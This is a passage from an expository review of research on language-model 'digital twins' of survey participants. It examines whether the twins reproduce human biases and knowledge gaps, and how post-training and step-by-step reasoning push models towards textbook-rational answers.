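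*F*(*t*) is the share of people who have adopted the product, *f*(*t*) is the rate of new adoption, *p* is the influence of advertising and *q* is the influence of other people. With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.15, about 4% of the population is adopting per year when half of people have adopted. A researcher can study the effect of imitation by changing *q* and seeing how the adoption curve changes.

Zeng and colleagues imagine replacing the Bass model with 100 language-model agents, including Novy, who loves gadgets, and Stony, who distrusts them. One step of the Bass model usually stands for a year, so a chat between Novy and Stony that takes minutes has to represent a year of influence. If they chat freely, they may never mention the product, but if the researcher keeps them on the subject, she partly scripts the conversation. Stony also has to stay in character while changing his mind believably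 over the decades. At the end, the researcher has an adoption curve and a lot of dialogue, but no parameters like the Bass model's *p* and *q* to adjust. The agents are too detailed for her to isolate a cause but not realistic enough to pass for people, which Zeng and colleagues compare to the uncanny valley.

Much of this concerns agents that interact over many years. A twin that answers one question about a factory doesn't have to compress a year into a chat, and the researcher can change the frame while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Zeng and colleagues accept that language models can predict individual behaviour in well-defined situations. They consider the models weak tools for explaining behaviour, and that objection also applies to twins. Even a perfect D would show that people gamble more in the loss frame without showing why.

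Asking the twin for its reasons won't settle the matter. Hullman and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning can omit the part of the prompt that changed its answer. Denise's twin might explain that it gambled because she worries about the workers' families, when the only difference between the two prompts was that one was worded in terms of saving jobs and the other in terms of losing them.

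## Whether current twins reproduce biases and gaps in knowledge

Researchers found early on that simulated people know too much. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, reran four classic experiments with simulated participants. One was about the "wisdom of crowds", in which people's guesses about a quantity vary widely, but the errors partly cancel and the middle guess is often good. With some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, much of this variation disappeared because too many simulated participants gave the right number. Aher and colleagues called this "hyper-accuracy distortion".

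Those participants were little more than names. A digital twin's persona prompt contains hundreds of the person's own answers, including wrong ones. These answers might show the model what she doesn't know and where her judgement errs.

Most of the evidence on whether twins reproduce human biases and gaps in knowledge comes from one panel of Americans. For Twin-2K-500, Toubia and colleagues surveyed 2,058 people in four rounds, for nearly two and a half hours per person. The questions covered personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and 48 of them came from 16 well-known experiments on judgement and choice. Participants took those experiments twice to show how consistent their answers were. The twins' accuracy was about 72%, which is 88% of the participants' consistency with their own earlier answers. But the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found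 in the participants.

Peng and colleagues then invited the same panel back for 19 new studies between April and June 2025 and put the same questions to the twins, which ran on GPT-4.1. 1,784 people took part, many of them in several studies. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as willingness to share a news story and interest in a job. They also tested twins given less personal information.

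| Persona prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full profile added almost nothing to accuracy, though it helped the twins rank people in the right order. The twins' average answers differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only about ten people.

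Part of the weakness lies in the profiles, whose hundreds of survey answers are evidently less useful for predicting a person's next answer than one might expect. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on the same profiles and other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even with answers from 650 people, the correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given no answers to the question, did about as well as XGBoost trained on answers from 180 people.

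The profiles included each person's results on 85 cognitive test questions and on the 16 bias experiments, so they contained plenty of evidence of human error. The prompt also included an instruction to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". A lack of evidence or instruction therefore doesn't explain any hyper-rationality that remained.

### Facts that people don't know

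Twins mostly fail to reproduce knowledge gaps. For example, they gave near-perfect answers about hotel and rental charges. In another of the 19 studies, they were more aware than their human counterparts that recommendation algorithms respond to what a user has watched before.

Zhang and Ma checked whether this depends on the model. They built twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants with six models: three versions of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max, Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They repeated the original experiments, including the one on the number of African countries. Gemma's twins answered 54 in 99.3% of cases, Qwen's in 99.95% and gpt-oss's in 93%.

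People who had first seen a low number guessed 26 countries on average, and those who had seen a high number guessed 48. For Qwen and Gemma, the two averages differed by 0.03. On a second question, about the height of the tallest redwood, the twins' average guesses were much closer to the true figure of about 380 feet than people's were. People guessed 166 feet on average after a low number and 839 feet after a high one, while every model's averages fell between 316 and 427.

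The twins may have resisted the anchors in the African question only because they already had the answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on classic psychological effects and found anchoring wherever the model lacked the relevant knowledge. To measure the twins' susceptibility to anchoring, a builder should use quantities that the model can't recall, such as the number of chairs in an invented village hall.

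A twin can have too much information about hotel fees and still lack basic facts about its own person's life. When Peng and colleagues asked about family background, almost all the twins gave high school as their father's highest level of education. The participants' fathers had a normal mix of education levels, and presumably most participants knew how long theirs had stayed at school. The persona prompt didn't include this information, so the model made the same plausible guess for nearly everyone.

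Twins of people at an earlier date raise a further difficulty, because the model may have information about later events. Zhang and Ma simulated participants in an American survey from August 2020. Their prompts gave the correct date, no date, or a false date in 2008 or 2079, and some replaced the Covid pandemic with an invented one. Gemma's accuracy stayed between 0.784 and 0.788 throughout. Most of the models could report the date they had received, but it made little difference to their answers. This suggests that putting a date in the prompt is a poor way to remove later knowledge, though it doesn't prove that the twins answered with hindsight.

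### Choices without the usual mistakes

Missing knowledge can't explain a bias that needs no ignorance. Suppose a die has four red faces and two green ones, and a player wins a pound for each roll she predicts correctly. If she always says red, she wins two thirds of the time. Many people instead say red on about two thirds of the rolls, which psychologists call probability matching. This wins only

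(2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9

of the time, or 56%. In two tasks of this kind, 36% and 30% of the Twin-2K-500 participants chose the better strategy. With five of Zhang and Ma's six models, every twin or nearly every twin did, and with the sixth, DeepSeek V4-Flash, 98% and 97% did. A persona prompt full of someone's past mistakes made almost no difference here.

The twins also failed to reproduce the sunk-cost effect, and usually reversed it. In people, an earlier payment lowered the average answer by 4.24 points. With five of the models, it raised the average answer, by between 0.88 points (Qwen) and 11.47 points (Gemma). A perfectly rational twin would ignore the payment, so these results differ from rational behaviour as well as from people's behaviour.

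*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* also tested gpt-oss-120b for the sunk-cost effect and found none, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people. The researchers varied the subject of the scenario, the labels and the persona, with 160 answers in each condition. None of these changes made the model more willing to continue with a failing project. But the researchers told the model outright in the scenarios that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, so it had little to work out. The same model showed a reversed effect in Zhang and Ma's twins, so its reaction to past spending seems to depend on the task.

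Another example is omission bias, the tendency to accept a larger risk of harm from doing nothing over a smaller risk from acting. About 45% of the participants refused a vaccine in a scenario that tested for this bias. Among the twins from five of the models, between 0.2% and 9.4% refused. A health department that used one of those five models to plan a vaccination campaign would expect few people to refuse.

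In the 19 new studies, twins chose the answers that reflect good quantitative judgement much more often than people did. They were also more likely to take their future recommendations into account when choosing what to watch. Their decisions about which news to share depended on whether the source was trustworthy, while people's did not. These last two differences are less clearly matters of rationality. Someone who picks a film without considering how it will affect later recommendations may just care more about other things.

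Peng and colleagues also count the twins' lack of an attraction effect as hyper-rationality. They gave 501 people newly written choices between printers, televisions and phone plans. Adding a product plainly worse than one of the options drew people towards that option but had no detectable effect on the twins. However, the twins chose that option far more often than people did across the whole experiment. In the researchers' statistical model, the gap was large enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing it to about 94%. If most twins would have chosen that option anyway, the added product could change few of their choices, so the missing effect may come from lopsided product preferences instead of better reasoning.

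The same experiment tested the compromise effect, in which a new option makes an existing one more popular by turning it into the middle choice. Neither twins nor people showed the effect overall, so its absence in the twins isn't evidence of a distortion. In an exploratory analysis, the effect did appear among people who spent longest on their choices, which suggests that making a twin careless wouldn't necessarily make it more human.

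Twins that are too rational can still reflect differences between people. Across the 19 studies, correlations between people and their twins were higher than average on outcomes that involved cognition. If Denise's twin and her brother's twin both score too high on a reasoning test, the better reasoner's twin may still score higher. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. This is consistent with the twins' answers reflecting too much knowledge, but Peng and colleagues suggest that such people may just be better represented in the training data.

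### Biases that survive

Current twins reproduce some biases reliably. In the Linda problem, all six of Zhang and Ma's models rated "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". All six also reproduced false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's opinions. Five of the six were more likely to choose to make a trip to save money when the saving was large relative to the price, as people are. Five also set the compensation for accepting a risk higher than the payment for removing it.

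Gemma reproduced 5 of the 16 effects, Qwen and gpt-oss 6 each, the two older DeepSeek models 7 each, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 11. These counts don't reflect large differences in effect size. The table compares some of the effects in people and in the twins.

| Measure | People | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries in Africa: rise after a high anchor | 21.9 | 14.6 | 0 to 7.5 |
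| Tallest redwood: rise after a high anchor, in feet | 673 | 67 | 2 to 82 |
| Linda: extra rating for "feminist bank teller" | 0.95 | 2.26 | 0.49 to 2.70 |
| Framing: extra risk-taking in the loss version | 0.99 | 1.51 | 0.14 to 2.67 |
| Sunk cost: change after an earlier payment | −4.24 | −1.42 | +0.88 to +11.47 |
| Refusing the vaccine | 45% | 58% | 0.2% to 9.4% |
| Choosing more winning marbles at worse odds | 36% | 43% | 0% to 99% |

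Qwen is counted as anchoring on the redwood question, although its twins' estimates differed by only 2 feet between conditions, compared with 673 feet for people. Such a small difference is statistically significant because there are about a thousand twins per condition and their answers vary very little. All six models pass this half of the anchoring test, but none produces more than an eighth of the human effect.

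The framing results err in the other direction, as DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen both showed a larger effect than people. Zhang and Ma count DeepSeek as a failure because its twins remained averse to risk, on average, in both versions. They count Qwen as a success because its twins switched from avoiding risk to seeking it, as people did, although their effect was 2.7 times as large as the human one. Both judgements are defensible, but a regulator who used either model to predict the effect of a change in wording would overestimate it.

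The last row of the table fits least well with the idea that twins are simply too rational. The task offers a choice between a small tray of marbles and a large one that has more winning marbles but a lower chance of drawing one. The large tray was chosen by 36% of people, 87% of Qwen's twins and 99% of Gemma's, but almost never by the twins from two of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss. Zhang and Ma correctly record all five models as failing to reproduce the human result, but Qwen and Gemma failed by making the mistake much more often than people do.

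Twins can also reproduce a group's bias while revealing little about which people have it. In the Linda task, the correlation between twins' ratings and those of the people they represent was between −0.03 and 0.03 for every model. Gemma, which reproduced the fewest effects, had the highest average correlation across all the tasks, at 0.29. A builder choosing among these models would have to decide whether it matters more that the twins reproduce the group's biases or that each twin resembles its person.

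### The exception of DeepSeek V4-Flash

DeepSeek V4-Flash makes it hard to say that twins in general are hyper-rational. It had the same persona prompts and instructions as the other five models, yet only it reproduced the sunk-cost effect, omission bias and the marble result. It was also the only model to show myside bias, judging a dangerous foreign car more harshly than a dangerous American car abroad. On the question about African countries, its twins guessed 30 after a low anchor and 45 after a high one, so many of them must have missed a question that other models almost always got right.

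A language model can evidently reproduce more of people's errors than most of these twins do. Most studies test only one model, so their results may be specific to that model. V4-Flash is the latest of the three DeepSeek models in the comparison and has the most biases, so newer models are not always more rational.

But V4-Flash had lower overall accuracy than DeepSeek V3-0324 (0.697 versus 0.720), which reproduced four fewer effects. Realistic errors can lower accuracy, so the correlations between twins' answers and people's are stronger evidence that V4-Flash was not a better predictor. On the vaccine question, it came closest to the right number of refusals, but its correlation was only 0.08, compared with 0.15 for DeepSeek V3.1, which produced far too few refusals. On the sunk-cost task, V4-Flash's correlation was 0.007.

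Its twins therefore reproduce the biases of a group better than those of the particular people they represent. That could be enough for the health department, which needs to know roughly how many people will refuse the vaccine. But V4-Flash would overestimate refusals by 13 percentage points, and it still maximised almost every time in the guessing tasks. It would help very little in predicting Denise's own decision.

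### Effects that the people didn't show

In some of the 19 studies, twins showed an effect that people didn't. In the green energy scenario, only people followed the default. Peng and colleagues also gave the same 600 participants a scenario about organ donation, where the default had no detectable effect on people but a strong one on their twins. Because the twins showed a bias here that people didn't, calling them hyper-rational describes only the green energy result.

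The donation scenario came word for word from a famous 2003 paper by Johnson and Goldstein, which found a large default effect. The twins thus matched the published study but not the people they represented. Leakage from the training data is the obvious possible explanation. The contrast with the energy scenario is less clear than it looks, because that scenario was also adapted from a published experiment, with the energy companies renamed. Its results may have been less prominent in the training data, or the new names may have been enough to obscure the match. The twins also leaned slightly in the human direction on energy, but too slightly to distinguish from chance.

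The study of news sharing shows a similar pattern. Earlier research found that people share fewer false political headlines if they first consider accuracy. Peng and colleagues tested this with 1,003 people and 16 entertainment headlines, such as a true one about a stolen solid gold toilet and a false one about a singing spider. After the twins rated the accuracy of other headlines, their preference for sharing true stories over false ones grew by 0.61 points on a six-point scale. For people, the change was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The twins' response could reflect good sense or just match what the earlier research predicts, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

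*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) shows that a model can readily adopt a bias from a report of other people's behaviour. The researchers gave ChatGPT and Qwen experimental results from people who were either averse to losses or keen on gains, then offered the models gambles with equal chances of winning and losing. The models' choices followed whichever results they had been shown. Because those results were in the prompt, this is not direct evidence of what models retain from training. Still, a twin's loss aversion may come from a study in its prompt or training data rather than from the person it represents.

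All 16 effects in Zhang and Ma's comparison come from published research, some of it fifty years old. Exposure to this research could lead a model to reproduce the usual mistake, or to recognise the problem and give the textbook answer. The score of 5 to 11 is therefore an uncertain guide to how many biases the same models would show in unfamiliar situations.

Experts were worse at predicting twins' responses than humans' responses. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics and managers, to predict the effects of five experiments on humans and on twins. The true effect fell within the margin of error of their average prediction in all five experiments for humans, but in only two for twins. On this evidence, a company that wants to know how customers will respond to a default might do as well to ask a few dozen specialists as to use twins.

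### Newer models and other kinds of task

Peng and colleagues reran their studies with GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, and with a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on the panel's earlier answers. None did significantly better overall than the original GPT-4.1. Reducing the randomness of GPT-4.1's output raised the correlation slightly, to 0.23. But this comparison measured accuracy, correlation and spread across all the outcomes, only ten of which tested rational decision-making, so a model could have become much more or less biased without noticeably changing the overall results.

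Newer models have since surpassed all of these, and the twin studies offer little evidence on whether the newest ones reproduce the classic biases. For example, the economic games that Park and colleagues used don't test for anchoring or the sunk cost fallacy.

Studies of models without a detailed persona have mixed results. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) summarises several of them. Imannezhad and colleagues found that 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements violated the standard being tested, compared with 58.5% of people's. Takenami and colleagues found that models trained to reason anchored less in price negotiations, but Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told to ignore the anchor. One study found that models favoured change over the status quo, and another found the opposite. Because the results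 depend so much on the model and the task, nobody can safely infer a new twin's behaviour from an older one's.

The twin studies are also less independent of one another than they might appear. Toubia and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, and Zhang and Ma all drew on the same panel of Americans, who answer online surveys for pay and may have seen some of the classic problems before. Nearly all the twins are general-purpose models given a long persona prompt. In most tasks apart from the economic games, participants only say what they would do. Denise might say in a survey that she would switch tariffs and then not get round to it, in which case a twin that matched her answer perfectly would still be wrong about her bill.

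Commercial twins often start from different material. Kinzinger and Hartmann point out that published research has lacked twins built from the mixed records that companies already hold, such as loyalty-card data and repeated customer surveys. Purchase records could be better evidence of some biases than a questionnaire. Eight years of unchanged energy bills are better evidence of Denise's inertia than her score on a personality test, and a twin that had those bills might well predict that she won't switch. But it could do so just by extending the pattern, without being any more likely to stay with the default on her pension or her phone contract.

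## Why language models lean towards the rational answer

Most twins choose the textbook answer even when their persona prompts contain many of the person's own mistakes, so the cause is probably the underlying model. Post-training is the most obvious candidate, because developers reward the model for answers that are correct or that human raters like, whether or not most people would give them. The step-by-step reasoning that many models do before answering could also contribute, as could the research on human error in their training text.

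### Before and after post-training

The most direct test is to compare a base model with the assistant that developers made from it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) did this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They used Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments in text form with about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants. Each entry is a transcript of one person's session, including the instructions and every question and answer. In one experiment, participants see strings of letters such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk", and press one key for English words and another for the rest.

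The researchers run the model on the transcript and record the probability it gave to each of the participant's responses. They score these probabilities with the logarithmic penalty used for forecasts, which is low when the model gave a high probability to what the person did.

Across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, the base model beat its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The average gap, measured as Cohen's *d*, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These gaps are small. If the penalties of two models followed bell curves with the same spread, a gap of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen penalty from the model trained to follow instructions exceeded a randomly chosen one from the base model about 53% of the time.

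The gap is growing, at least in the Qwen family. For instruction-trained models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models became better at predicting people. Recent post-training, rather than general progress in language modelling, therefore seems to make models less human-like.

Post-training must change which response a model treats as most likely, even if it also makes the model overconfident. Binz and colleagues found that an assistant's most likely response matched the participant's actual response less often than its base model's did. If post-training only made models overconfident, so that they left no room for the noise in people's responses, the assistant and its base model would have the same most likely response and would match participants equally often.

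This doesn't yet show that assistants are more rational, because the penalty measures how far a model is from people but not in which direction. The gap was largest in reasoning tasks, where, Binz and colleagues suggest, training for correct answers overwrites the base model's heuristics and biases. But it was also large in language experiments like the one with "bunkpunk", where rationality hardly matters.

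### Why personal details add so little

Binz and colleagues also tested whether information about the participant would improve the models' predictions. They put a short interview before the transcript, giving the person's age, gender, nationality and education, and any available diagnoses or questionnaire scores. The effect on the predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 for both base models and assistants. The interview helped no more in studies of child development, where age is known to matter.

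In the mega-study by Peng and colleagues, by contrast, a full profile raised the correlation between twins and people from 0.08 to 0.20. The two results are closer than they look, because a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people, and a gain of that size would barely change an average penalty. The full profile also barely changed accuracy in the mega-study.

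The studies also gave the models different information. A Psych-201 transcript includes everything the participant has done so far in the task. Once a model has processed Denise's last 40 choices between gambles, knowing her age adds little. The twins in the mega-study had no such record, but they had hundreds of answers to other questions, whereas Binz and colleagues usually had a handful of facts. It is still unclear whether a full profile would improve predictions in laboratory tasks. The near-zero correlations that Zhang and Ma found for the Linda problem suggest that it might not help much in predicting biases.

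### How rewards hide disagreement

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give a formula for what post-training may be doing. In a common method, the model earns a reward *r* for answers that raters approve of and pays a penalty for straying from the base model. In theory, the best it can do is to give each answer *x* the probability

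π\*(*x*) ∝ π₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*),

where π₀(*x*) is the base model's probability, *β* is the strength of the penalty and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose that half of a town would refuse a vaccine and a base model predicts this correctly. Raters prefer acceptance, so it earns 2 more points of reward than refusal, and *β* is 1. Training multiplies the odds of accepting by e², or about 7.4, so the model now accepts 88% of the time. On another question, 95% of the town gives the approved answer, but the base model, whose answers are slightly noisy, gives it 80% of the time. The same reward difference raises this to 97%, which is closer to the truth. Such training should therefore make the model more accurate when nearly everyone gives the approved answer and less accurate when people are divided.

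Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, found this pattern. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and choices between gambles, and asks a model what share of a group chose each option. The basic score is

*S* = 100 × (1 − TVD(*P*, *Q*) / TVD(*P*, *U*)).

*P* is the human distribution, *Q* is the model's prediction and *U* is an even split between the options. TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If people split 80–20 and the model predicts 70–30, the model is off by 10 points and an even split is off by 30, so the model scores 67.

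The researchers compared 13 base models with their instruction-trained versions. Where people nearly agreed, the training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94, and eventually turned into a loss. For a yes-or-no question, the loss begins at a split of about 76–24. Even the best models did very badly on questions about conspiracy theories, often worse than if they had predicted an even split. Belief in such theories is the kind of opinion that developers train assistants not to express.

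Overall, though, assistants did far better on this benchmark than base models. The top assistant, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the top base model scored 15.9. That seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, but much of the difference may come from the scoring. Hu and colleagues scored base models on the probability they gave each option as the next word, but let assistants state their predictions as percentages, which suited the assistants much better. Binz and colleagues used next-word probabilities for both. Stating percentages for a group is also a different task from predicting one person's next response. A model may accurately predict how many people in a group refuse a vaccine and still accept it every time it answers as a member of that group.

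Hu and colleagues broke down the training's effect statistically. They attributed a gain of 6.5 points to a direct effect, probably better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.7 points to the reduced variety of the models' answers.

### Games with a history

The clearest evidence that post-training pushes models towards rational answers comes from games. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people had made while bargaining over money, buying from a seller who might be lying, negotiating a price, or playing one of two simple games ten times. The models wrote no reasoning. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to one option over another, such as "accept" over "reject", and correlated these probabilities with people's choices.

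Excluding pairs that gave no usable predictions left 235 comparisons, and the base model won 213 of them. Among the largest models, the base model's correlation was typically higher by 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in negotiation, but by only 0.11 in the repeated games. Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons, so these are far from independent tests, but base models won most comparisons in every large family. When the prompt for bargaining and negotiation asked what a human would do, base models still beat the assistants in 105 of 108 comparisons, and prompts describing a selfish or emotional player made little difference.

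The result reverses when the players have no history. In the first round of bargaining, assistants won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Assistants also won on games that people played only once (57 to 14) and on choices between lotteries (62 to 28).

When people haggle, earlier offers might affect whether they accept a later one. Suppose Denise's neighbour offers her £60 for the £200 bicycle, then £90 with a remark about the rust, and finally £185. By now she is annoyed enough to refuse, although she has no other buyer. A model trained on approved answers will tend to predict that she accepts. That prediction would probably have been right if £185 had been the neighbour's opening offer.

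In the single-round games, post-training moved the models' predictions towards the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Shapira and colleagues calculated the equilibrium of each game. The base models' predictions correlated with it at 0.28 on average, the assistants' predictions at 0.41, and people's choices at 0.62. The shift made the predictions more accurate because people's choices were already fairly close to the equilibrium.

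Shapira and colleagues describe the answers that raters approve of as cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, but game theory recommends betrayal in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Post-training could therefore make a model too calculating in one game and too kind in another. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that models that differ from people usually cooperate more. In one of the first such studies, a version of GPT-3 with no instructions about its values always chose the split of money with the largest total for both players. To match people, the researchers had to simulate a population in which 52% were selfish, 32% wanted the largest total and 15% disliked inequality. Calling this version of GPT-3 hyper-rational would be misleading, because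 it was generous in a way that most people weren't.

### Reasoning before answering

Assistants often work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a model that calculates an expected value may be more likely to base its answer on it. Liu and colleagues tested this on models from 2024, using about 9,800 choices between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had faced each choice. The models predicted a person's choice either immediately or after reasoning step by step.

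With reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always choosing the higher expected value, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. The correlation was nearly as high (0.90) when GPT-4o made the choices itself. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to what people had done.

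Reasoning didn't simply make the predictions worse, however.

| Model | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people | Squared error against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, immediate | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.114 |
| Llama 3 70B, reasoning | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.163 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, immediate | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.137 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4o, immediate | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.199 |
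| GPT-4o, reasoning | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.164 |

With reasoning, all three models became more rational and correlated better with people, but squared error rose for two of them. GPT-4o's error may have fallen because its predictions without reasoning were noisy, as the researchers asked it only once per gamble. The two measures disagree because a reasoning model more often picks the gamble most people prefer, but it makes the same choice every time, while people are split. If 65% of people choose a gamble, a model that always predicts it identifies the more popular option but has a squared error of 0.35², or 0.12, compared with 0.15², or 0.02, for a model that predicts an even split.

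Always choosing the option with the higher expected value would have given a correlation of 0.48 with people's choices. GPT-4o with reasoning reached 0.61, so when it departed from that rule, it tended to depart in the same direction as people.

Two findings about lotteries are mostly compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Shapira and colleagues compared assistants with base models and found that post-training improved predictions of people's choices between lotteries. Liu and colleagues compared assistants with people and found that the assistants were too rational about lotteries. An assistant can be more rational than people and still predict them better than a model that makes poor use of the odds. Liu and colleagues found that even GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities completely when it answered immediately. Neither study shows whether an assistant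 that reasons would still beat a base model on a measure that penalises false certainty, because the assistants in the first study wrote no reasoning and the second study included no base models.

The disagreement between Shapira and colleagues and Binz and colleagues is harder to resolve. Psych-201 includes many risky choices, and post-training made predictions of them worse, as it did for every other kind of task. The measures explain part of the disagreement. If 60% of people take one lottery and 40% take another, a model that predicts 99% and 1% has them in the right order, which is all that a correlation rewards, but it incurs a heavy logarithmic penalty. Yet assistants also picked the participant's actual response in Psych-201 less often, which overconfidence can't explain. Perhaps history matters here too, since the lotteries came one at a time and the transcripts include the person's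 earlier choices. Researchers could check by deleting those choices and seeing whether assistants then predict better than models without post-training.

Evidence on later reasoning models is thin. Hu and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in four models from 2025. More reasoning raised o4-mini's score from 27.8 to 29.0 and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 40.8 to 39.5. The changes for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were about as small. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberation is too rational to match people's quick judgements, but the changes are too small to need much explanation. The reasoning models in Psych-201 are newer and had a slightly larger gap than instruction-trained ones. But the researchers scored them on the probability of the next response, without letting them reason first, so the result reflects the effect of reasoning training, not of reasoning before a response.

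Guided reasoning can even make a model more human-like. Cera Palatsi and colleagues used an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played one-round games against random opponents. Players got 10 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got *S* points and the defector got *T*. Varying *S* from 0 to 10 and *T* from 5 to 15 gives 121 games, some rewarding cooperation and others punishing it.

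People cooperated 48% of the time. When Llama 3.1 had to answer with only the label of its choice, it cooperated almost at random, whatever the payoffs. It was then prompted to reason through each game in set steps, and a second model was used to discard answers with faulty logic. With these changes, and without personas, Llama cooperated 40% of the time, in largely the same games as people. For example, it cooperated more when a cooperator couldn't end up with less than her opponent. The largest group of human players had followed the same rule.

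With the same procedure, Qwen 2.5 stayed close to the Nash equilibrium and Mistral cooperated 72% of the time. All three are small models that had been through post-training, so neither post-training nor reasoning inevitably leads to the textbook answer. As with DeepSeek V4-Flash, the result depends heavily on the particular model. The match with Llama is also less impressive because the researchers refined the procedure in stages, with the human results available for comparison. Their registered predictions for games not yet tried on people will be a fairer test.

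### Biases that models keep

Some biases have become more common as models improved. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 classic questions to 12 models, 100 times each. Six of the questions were about preferences. In one, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In a second version, she has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both versions, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second. The other ten questions were about beliefs, such as how likely an event is given how common it is in general, and their answers follow from probability and statistics.

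Newer and larger models were more human-like about preferences and more rational about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave the human answer to five of the six preference questions and the rational answer to all ten belief questions. Its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, gave the rational answer to only two of the ten. Claude 3 Opus gave the human answer to four preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so for only one.

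The study appeared in January 2026, but its models date from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so it is a weak guide to current ones. "Human-like" here means only that the model gave the answer most people give. If 70% of people give a biased answer and a model always gives it, the model is more biased than the population.

These results are compatible with the highly rational gambling that Liu and colleagues found. In the question about $1,000 and $2,000, the safe option and the gamble have the same expected value, so a model can follow the human pattern without giving up any expected money. In most of Liu and colleagues' gambles, one option had a higher expected value, so a model that calculated the expected values had a reason to choose that option.

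The models' beliefs weren't always rational either. In another task, the models saw a chart of 40 past values and forecast later ones. Each value was a fraction *ρ* of the one before, plus a random shock. If *ρ* is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 10 for the next value and almost zero for the one five steps ahead. People forecast as if *ρ* were higher than it is, so they overestimate how long a high value will last. The large models forecast the next value well but made the same mistake as people five steps ahead. A model may therefore lose a bias on easy questions and still show it on harder ones. The Linda problem is another exception. It concerns beliefs and has an easy correct answer, but all six of Zhang and Ma's models got it wrong.

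Bini and colleagues suspect that human feedback teaches models to share people's preferences, while more data and computing power help them find correct statistical answers. They didn't compare assistants with base models, so their explanation of the role of human feedback is untested. But raters plausibly reward some biases, because they have biases themselves. Itzhak and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that instruction training had introduced cognitive biases that the base models lacked.

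### Biases that models copy

The remaining possible cause is the training text. Liu and colleagues point out that articles and books are edited to remove mistakes in logic, so a model trained on them could represent people as more logical than they are. This might explain part of what base models get wrong about people, but it can't explain why assistants are further from people than base models are, since both learned from the same text.

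The text also includes decades of research on biases, and *Mimicry without understanding* suggests that a model can pick up a bias from the papers that document it. The researchers gave GPT-4o the abstract of one of three papers on loss aversion, then offered it coin tosses that would win $6 or lose some other amount. They used its choices to calculate *λ*, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. Someone with a *λ* of 2 would refuse to risk $4 to win $6, because the loss counts as $8.

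With no abstract, GPT-4o's *λ* was 1.09, close to neutral. It rose to 1.79 after an abstract reporting that people's average was 1.96, and was 1.04 after one reporting 1.07. Qwen 2.5's *λ* moved in the same direction but much less. In a related experiment with invented results, the size of the study described in the prompt (10,583 people or 43) made almost no difference.

The prompt with the abstracts told the models to answer using only the information provided, which comes close to asking them to imitate what the abstracts describe. But Bini and colleagues found a similar effect without that instruction. When they gave models a summary of the main human biases in choices under risk and told them to avoid these mistakes, rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%.

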